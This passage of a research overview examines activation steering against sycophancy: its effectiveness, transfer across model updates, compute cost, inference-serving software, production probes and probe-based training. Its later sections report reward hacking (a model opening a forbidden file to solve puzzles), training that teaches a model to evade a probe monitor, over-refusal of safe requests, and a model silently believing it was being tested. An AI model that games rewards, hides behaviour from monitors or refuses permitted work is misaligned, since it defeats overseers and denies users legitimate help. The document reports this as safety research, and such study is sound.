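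*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper, describes the method. It trains a predictor at each layer to detect the concept, finds the direction that most influences the predictions, and adds that direction at every layer. This is a stronger intervention than adding one mean-difference vector at one layer. The task is also to insert a concept, and a larger model may simply be better at writing as someone who fears marriage.

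However, Ali and others reported in 2025 that CAA was less effective in larger models, in work on Llama 2 and refusal. Both findings may be right, since they concern different methods, behaviours and model generations.

Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer Llama 3.1 8B towards 49.3% of the concepts when they used the same token as the *Science* paper, and towards about 95% with their full method. A gap between a small model and a large one could therefore reflect how well the steering method suits each of them.

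How well steering works also depends on the behaviour being steered. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets on which steering worked well were largely the same in Llama and Qwen (a rank correlation of 0.77). For sycophancy, though, Buchan found very different results in Llama and Mistral models of similar size. A stronger response to steering isn't always an advantage, since random vectors also noticeably reduced sycophancy in Qwen 3 32B.

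### Recovery in mid-answer

Large models may also resist steering while they write. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them with SAE features for unrelated subjects. In one reply, Llama 3.3 70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability fairly well, even though the steering was active throughout.

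Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, improved in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no restarts occurred in 7,892 replies. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed replies that returned to the subject without announcing it. They also can't tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference between the models.

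The model seems to restart mostly in reaction to the off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. About 95% of those restarts succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. Its continuations averaged 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 54.5 after its own correction, and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of the same length. Having relevant text to continue from therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

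Steering against sycophancy would probably trigger fewer restarts than the steering in this experiment, because a candid answer is still about the user's question and gives the model less in the text to react to. The experiment also used steering far stronger than a developer would release, strong enough that first attempts averaged only about 30 out of 100 for relevance. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering for honesty or other safety-related behaviour.

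Prompts could make recovery from steering a practical problem. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the subject if it drifted raised its rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A system prompt that tells a model to check and revise its replies might similarly weaken a steering vector, which is another reason to test the two together.

### Long conversations and reasoning

Evidence on long conversations is limited. Aamir and Bin Adil used conversations of only two turns. Vennemeyer and colleagues used longer ones, and Lu and colleagues ran a few replays, but neither group measured how long a correction for sycophancy lasts.

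Short tests may make steering look more effective than it is. Suppose a model's preference for the correct answer starts at 2 and each objection lowers it by 1. The preference becomes negative after the third objection, or after the fourth if steering adds a constant 1.5. Steering would look completely effective in a test with three objections, but it would have delayed the failure by only one turn. Real conversations are less regular, and a vector added to earlier turns may have a cumulative effect, so only longer tests can show whether steering prevents the failure or just delays it.

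McKenzie and colleagues note that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often correct themselves even without steering. This could make them more likely to undo a correction made by steering, but the experiment did not test this because Llama 3.3 70B is not a reasoning model. A developer would need to check both the written reasoning and the final answer, because steering might change one without changing the other.

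### When the model is updated

Updating a model changes the weights that produce its activations, so an old vector may no longer work. Several experiments suggest that vectors often still work after further training. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that vectors for personality traits, built on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, also worked on Vicuna, which other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. The vectors also worked on a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese with LoRA, even when the prompts were in Chinese.

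*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measures the loss more directly. The researchers trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and exchanged them between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, and between two versions of Llama 3.1. They calculated

transfer = (score with the other model's vectors − score with none) / (score with its own vectors − score with none)

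Transfer is the gain from another version's vectors divided by the gain from the model's own. If a model scores 40 without vectors, 60 with its own and 52 with another version's, the transfer is 12/20, or 0.6. Most swaps of vectors between versions produced a worthwhile gain. The honesty direction mentioned above also restored honesty in a model that further training had made broadly misaligned.

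These transfers are between related models, which is close to what happens in an update. But none of the experiments measured whether a sycophancy correction and its side effects stay the same from one chatbot release to the next. A vector could keep most of its intended effect while, for example, its overlap with refusal changed.

If the new model's activations have a different length, the old vector can't be added. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes how to convert vectors from a small model to a larger one in the same family, using a learned linear map. The developer can also compute a new vector from the saved examples, which is usually simpler.

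Each part of a correction needs different treatment after an update:

| Part | Same architecture, further training | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions | Reuse | Reuse |
| The model's own replies and their labels | Generate and label again | Generate and label again |
| Steering vector | Compare the old one with a new one | Compute a new one |
| Layer and coefficient | Check the old values and retune if needed | Choose again |
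| Capping limit or condition threshold | Recompute from new activations | Recompute from new activations |
| SAE | Check that its features still work | Obtain or train a new one |
| Tests of behaviour and side effects | Repeat in full | Repeat in full |

An old SAE may still work, since McKenzie and colleagues steered instruction-tuned Gemma models with SAEs trained on the pretrained versions. If the developer has put the vector into a bias, the update may overwrite it, and the developer would then have to add it again.

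Fine-tuned corrections also have to be carried over when a model is updated. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) shows that developers can subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and add the difference to a newer version. This worked between Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, so developers don't always have to redo a fine-tuned correction from scratch after an update.

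The developer should test the new model without any correction before reapplying one, because an update can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. If the update reduced it, the old vector could mainly reduce agreement with true statements, as Buchan's did under a neutral prompt.

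## Cost and current practice

Steering adds one vector to an activation, which takes almost no computation. Most of the effort goes into other work, especially testing the correction and running software that can access the activations.

### Building and testing a correction

A single GPU could build a steering vector for a model with 27 billion parameters in about seven minutes. This estimate assumes 2,000 contrasting pairs, about as many as Kelkar and colleagues used, with 200 tokens in each of the 4,000 texts, or 800,000 tokens in total. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token (one multiplication and one addition), or 54 billion, so processing all the texts takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The estimate also assumes that the GPU sustains 100 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for a data-centre chip.

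Training a LoRA on the same texts takes longer because it also runs backwards through the model and usually goes through the examples more than once. The backward pass roughly doubles the work when the original weights stay fixed, so three passes through the examples would take about 43 minutes at the same rate. Full fine-tuning would take a little over an hour and need far more memory. UC San Diego describes the steering method in the *Science* study as needing significantly less computing power than existing ways of influencing a model, which may well be true. In this example, steering saves about half an hour on one GPU compared with a LoRA.

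Some vectors take much more computation to build. Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles, or 330,000 in all. At 300 tokens per response, the model has to generate 99 million tokens, over 100 times as many as it reads in the example above, and a judge model then has to rate the responses. A developer can reuse the role averages for several corrections, but has to repeat the process for a new model.

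Testing usually takes more computation than building a simple mean-difference vector. If the developer tries eight coefficients at each of three layers on 200 prompts, with 400 tokens per prompt and reply, the model processes 1.9 million tokens. The final check could use the 4,212 prompts on which Lu and colleagues tested activation capping. Running these on both the steered and unsteered models, with 500 tokens per prompt and reply, adds 4.2 million tokens. The total of 6.1 million is nearly eight times the number of tokens processed to build the vector. The difference in time is even larger, because a model reads existing text in parallel but writes its replies one token at a time.

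People's time probably costs more than any of this. Reading 500 replies at a minute each takes a full working day, and someone also has to decide which replies are too blunt, too warm or wrong.

| Stage | Prompt | Steering vector | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | None required | Tens to thousands of contrasting pairs | Usually hundreds or more good replies |
| Building, in the example above | Minutes to hours of writing | About 7 GPU-minutes | About 43 GPU-minutes |
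| Trying another strength | Rewrite the text | Change one number | Scale the finished add-on, or train again |
| Final tests | Full set | Full set | Full set |
| Special serving software | None | Needed, unless the vector is in a bias | None if merged into the weights |
| After a model update | Test again | Recompute or check, retune, test again | Transfer or retrain, test again |

All three corrections need the same final tests, so a correction that is quick to build saves only a small part of the total time. Steering saves more time during tuning. A developer can try 24 combinations of layer and coefficient without building anything new, if the first run saved the activations at all three layers. Trying 24 sets of training data or settings for a LoRA would take about 17 hours on the same GPU.

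### The cost of each request

Gemma 2 27B, one of the models in the sycophancy experiments, has activations of 4,608 numbers. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,608 additions per token if the developer has already multiplied the vector by its coefficient. The rest of the forward pass takes about 54 billion operations per token, nearly 12 million times as many.

A prompt costs more, but how much more depends on caching. Without it, the model reads a 200-token instruction afresh for every request, which takes 200 × 54 billion, or 10.8 trillion operations. With prefix caching, the server keeps the results that attention computed for those tokens and reuses them. Every later token still has to attend to the instruction. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers, each with 32 attention heads of 128 numbers, so this takes about

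4 × 32 × 128 × 46 × 200 ≈ 151 million operations per token

or 0.28% of the forward pass. (The 4 covers a multiplication and an addition, once to compare tokens and once to combine them.)

A LoRA adds no computation at inference if the developer merges it into the weights, because the merged matrix W + ΔW is the same size as W. Keeping the LoRA separate lets the server use it for only some requests, but adds computation.

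The table gives the extra compute needed for a million requests, each with 500 input tokens and a 300-token reply. The uncorrected model needs 120 GPU-hours for these requests, assuming each GPU performs 100 trillion operations a second.

| Correction | Extra operations | Extra GPU time per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA merged into the weights | None | None |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,608 per token | 0.04 seconds |
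| Steering vector at all 46 layers | About 212,000 per token | 1.7 seconds |
| Separate LoRA of rank 8 on every large matrix | About 114 million per token | 15 minutes |
| 200-token instruction, cached | About 151 million per token | 20 minutes |
| 200-token instruction, not cached | 10.8 trillion per request, plus the above | About 30 hours |

On these figures, steering beats a cached prompt by a factor of more than 30,000, but the prompt adds so little to the total that the difference hardly matters. AXBENCH's first author, Zhengxuan Wu, made this argument in a blog post, *On representation steering* (2025). Wu pointed out that a short instruction becomes a negligible part of the total as conversations get longer, whereas steering vectors need extra files and engineering work. Wu advised researchers to start with a prompt and to stop calling steering efficient without measuring it. Wu's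 argument for steering was that users find it harder to override than a prompt.

The table also covers only arithmetic. Servers spend much of their time moving data and starting operations on the GPU, and steering can slow both.

### Measured speed

Companies and researchers usually serve open models with an inference engine, a program that processes many requests at once and keeps the GPU busy. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, gets part of its speed from CUDA graphs, which record the whole sequence of GPU operations in a forward pass. The engine can then replay the sequence without waiting for instructions from the CPU. Steering code that runs in ordinary Python between layers interrupts this replay, so even adding a vector can cause a large delay.

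Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, measured how much steering slows text generation. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B at a single layer, the average time between tokens was 154% higher with NNsight and 443% higher with TransformerLens, two tools researchers use to inspect models, than with unsteered vLLM. With their own system, which builds the steering into the recorded computation graph, it was 1.2% higher. They also tested nine methods that read or change activations, on four models with up to 123 billion parameters, and found an average throughput loss of 1.84%. One of the nine was the conditional steering that Lee and colleagues designed for refusals.

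An earlier system, *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), adds steering to vLLM. Xu, Mei and colleagues tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, using one A6000 GPU. They used all-zero steering vectors so that the replies stayed the same length and only the speed could change. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second the system produced than vLLM without steering.

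| Steering | One request at a time, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| One vector, all layers | 21.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors, all layers | 34.4% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

For long replies generated in batches, EasySteer was still 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two older steering libraries. The percentage losses would probably be smaller on a 27-billion-parameter model, which does much more ordinary computation per token. In Blum and colleagues' later tests, a version of EasySteer that uses CUDA graphs was about as fast as OrigaMI for simple steering. For more complex interventions, it had to use a slower mode, which reduced throughput by up to 39%.

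If steering added 1.2% to the work of the 27-billion-parameter model, a million requests would take about 86 extra minutes, compared with 20 for the cached instruction. The comparison is rough, because the 1.2% was measured on a smaller model and the 20 minutes was calculated from a count of operations. But it gives little reason to choose steering over a short cached prompt to save computation. Building the steering vector into a bias would avoid steering's overhead.

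Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can take much more time and memory to run. Blum and colleagues found that running an SAE at one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and running SAEs at five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. On Llama 3.1 70B, the five SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, leaving less memory for handling requests. A developer who steers with one fixed feature can avoid this overhead, because adding the feature's direction takes the same compute as adding any other vector, and the rest of the SAE doesn't need to be loaded.

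### Running steered and unsteered requests together

A server that handles many users at once combines tokens from different requests into one large table and sends it through the model. If only some users should get the correction, the software must identify their rows. One vLLM plug-in for interacting with activations reads the engine's record of where each request begins and ends, then applies each vector to the right rows. OrigaMI stores a yes-or-no value for each combination of request and intervention, and the steering code checks these values on the GPU.

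Steering can apply different corrections to requests in the same batch. A company could reduce deference on medical questions without changing its fiction-writing service or running two copies of the model. Servers can already do the same with LoRA. Systems such as S-LoRA keep one base model in memory and choose an add-on for each request. Every LoRA has the same mathematical form, so the same software can handle them all. Steering methods vary more, since some read one layer and change another.

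Steering can also prevent requests from sharing cached results. Suppose two requests begin with the same system prompt, and a vector changes the activations for every token of the first. The cached results for the system prompt then include the effect of steering, so the second request can't reuse them if it should run unsteered. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions for requests that share a cached beginning. CAA partly avoids the problem because it leaves the system prompt's activations unchanged.

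A server can also drop the correction without anyone noticing. An inference engine that runs short of memory may delete cached results and recompute them later. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in its setup, vLLM recomputed activations without the steering. A developer should therefore test a correction on the real server under heavy load, because testing one request at a time may never trigger the recomputation.

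Steering software also needs upkeep. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe an IBM plug-in for changing activations in vLLM, which they say the standard package doesn't allow. The plug-in's second version had to attach to the engine differently from the first. OrigaMI's developers have to mark by hand where their code should enter each new model architecture. vLLM does offer a way to extract activations, but it doesn't let users change them. Extraction also produces a lot of data, such as 268 MB for 8,000 tokens at four layers of Qwen3-8B.

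Ko and colleagues argue that providers need such tools because taking a faulty model out of service for retraining would be catastrophic for the people who depend on it. This overstates the problem for a large provider, which can keep the old model running while it gradually switches to a new one, much as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. The argument is stronger when no good earlier version exists. OrigaMI can also switch off a correction in microseconds, which could matter if the correction began to cause harm. By comparison, restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model.

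Customers of a closed model cannot use any of this software, because the activations stay on the provider's machines. To let them steer the model, the provider would have to accept their vectors or offer a menu of directions with adjustable strengths. The menu is safer, since Li and colleagues found that a vector for an innocent-sounding trait can weaken refusals, and a customer could build such a vector on purpose. Even with a menu, the provider would need to limit the strengths and test combinations of directions.

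### Demonstrations, audits and products

The best-known public example of steering is Golden Gate Claude. Researchers at Anthropic found an SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk about the bridge. In May 2024 the company let the public chat with this version for about a day. This showed that a provider could steer a commercial model on a public service, but the steering deliberately added a strange habit rather than correcting one. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, the researchers said the discovery might help make models safer in the future.

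Goodfire, an interpretability company, promoted steering as a tool for software developers. In *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering*, it said developers could only keep adjusting prompts or collecting training data, and offered direct control of a model's features as an alternative. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested the company's automatic steering tool. By September 2026 Goodfire's website was promoting a newer product, Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, though that alone doesn't mean the steering service has closed.

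Goodfire, which rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The funding and talks are evidence of commercial interest in interpretability, which includes much more than steering.

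AI companies also examine activations before they release a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Blum and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview as further examples. Auditors can also use steering, for example to see how a model behaves when they weaken a suspected concept. The vectors used in these tests aren't deployed, so an audit isn't evidence that users receive a steered model.

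A standing correction would be a vector, cap or condition that runs in ordinary conversations for as long as the model is in service. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a consumer chatbot has one. A company could build the vector into a bias term and release the change as a routine update, and users would notice only a difference in the chatbot's manner. Only the company could reliably say whether it uses such a correction, and ideally it would also publish the layer, strength and test results.

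### Reading activations in production

There is clearer evidence that real products read activations than that they change them. In *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails, which flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Blum and colleagues report that Google uses probes to detect misuse in its public Gemini service. They also describe tests in which Anthropic ran a series of increasingly sophisticated probes on real traffic. Only suspicious requests reached the probes that required more computation, so most requests needed little extra processing.

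A probe is easier to introduce than a steering vector because it doesn't change the model's answers. The company can run it in the background for weeks, compare its warnings with human judgement, and choose a threshold before using it to block anything. If the probe is wrong, it raises a false alarm or misses a problem, whereas a mistaken steering vector changes the answers, possibly in every conversation.

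Probes could also help avoid the loss of factual agreement that Buchan found. A probe could pass only the deferential replies to a second step, such as a new attempt under a stricter prompt. The new attempt would take extra computation only for those replies. If the probe selected one reply in 20 and all replies were the same length, the server would generate about 5% more text.

Probes still need upkeep. Google's work on Gemini suggests that a probe can become less accurate when users start sending different kinds of input, so the company may need several probes or new ones.

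### Turning the signal into training

Goodfire now uses directions and probes to change what a model learns. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach mechanistic shaping. The directions and probes are used only during training, and the correction becomes part of the weights, so the finished model needs no special software and costs nothing extra to run.

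The idea has precedents. In 2024 Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman reported in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that penalties based on linear probes made language models less sycophantic. In February 2026 Goodfire used probes as rewards to make a model hallucinate less, and reported in *Features as Rewards* that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards.

Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy at the training stage where OLMo 3 7B learns from preferences between pairs of replies. Qwen3-32B, a strong model, wrote most of the preferred replies, and Qwen3-0.6B, a weak one, wrote most of the rejected ones. Qwen3-32B is also more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo seems to learn the difference in sycophancy along with the difference in ability, even though a judge model found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Removing even 30,000 suspicious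 pairs barely helped.

They instead added a penalty to the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · average(ν²)

Here ν measures how much the model relies on sycophancy when it prefers one reply to the other. The version that worked best is called Gradient × Input. In its usual form, for an activation z and a sycophancy direction v of length 1,

ν = (z · v) × (slope of the preference along v)

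If z · v is 2 and the slope is 0.5, then ν and its square are both 1. If training reduces the slope to 0.1, ν falls to 0.2 and its square to 0.04, although the activation still contains just as much of the sycophancy direction. Training can therefore reduce the effect of sycophancy on the model's preference between replies without removing the model's ability to detect it. The sycophancy direction is a difference of means, computed much like an ordinary steering vector.

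The test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU. After each answer, the user told the model it was wrong and asked it to acknowledge the mistake. The score was the share of answers the model then changed. With the penalty, this share stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept nearly all the training's benefit on six ability benchmarks. Removing examples, changing the rewards and changing the prompts during training all gave a worse trade-off, roughly what a lower learning rate would achieve. Steering the model along the same direction during training did moderately well. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

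This is probably the most encouraging result for fixing sycophancy at its source, but the score as described counts every changed answer, including justified corrections. The comparison also leaves out steering the finished model as it runs. The penalty only stops preference training from adding sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 7B already had most of its sycophancy before that stage. Their tests differed from Goodfire's, which may explain why preference training mattered more in Goodfire's experiment, but a developer who uses the penalty could still end up with a sycophantic model.

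Using the method on a model already in use requires repeating a stage of training, so it can't replace an overnight fix. It may be possible to shorten the process. Fel and colleagues copied the weights of just five layers from the corrected model into one trained normally, and this reproduced much of the reduction, though they still had to train the corrected model first.

The researchers used a simpler method to prevent cheating, subtracting a probe's score from the reward during reinforcement learning. They tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, which had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could find the target number in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the probe's score subtracted, cheating nearly disappeared, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. Using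 a random direction in place of the probe had no such effect. The result carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where the normally trained model opened the forbidden file 99% of the time and the corrected models did so at most 0.4% of the time.

Training against a probe could also teach a model to represent the same behaviour in a way the probe no longer detects. This happened when training could change the activations directly to lower the probe's score, and its accuracy on the puzzles fell from 98% to 57%. When the score affected only the reward, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90%. A new probe reached 97% or 98% in either case. In the sycophancy experiment, the original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.93. A company that uses this method should therefore expect to rebuild its monitors afterwards and keep some tests that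 don't depend on the model's internals.

Training with an internal measure as the reward also has side effects. When the researchers used a measure of harmfulness as the whole reward, harmful replies became rare, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests that merely sounded dangerous. With much longer training, replies turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. The damage resembles the effects of steering too strongly, but setting a coefficient to zero doesn't undo it.

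According to Booth, the models in these tests are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the signals easier to use, but no experiment has yet confirmed this for the method. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Boston University, told TIME that the method could be a breakthrough, depending partly on whether the improvement justifies the work of finding and interpreting the signals. Earlier in the year, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's own leaders called such techniques immature and said that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.
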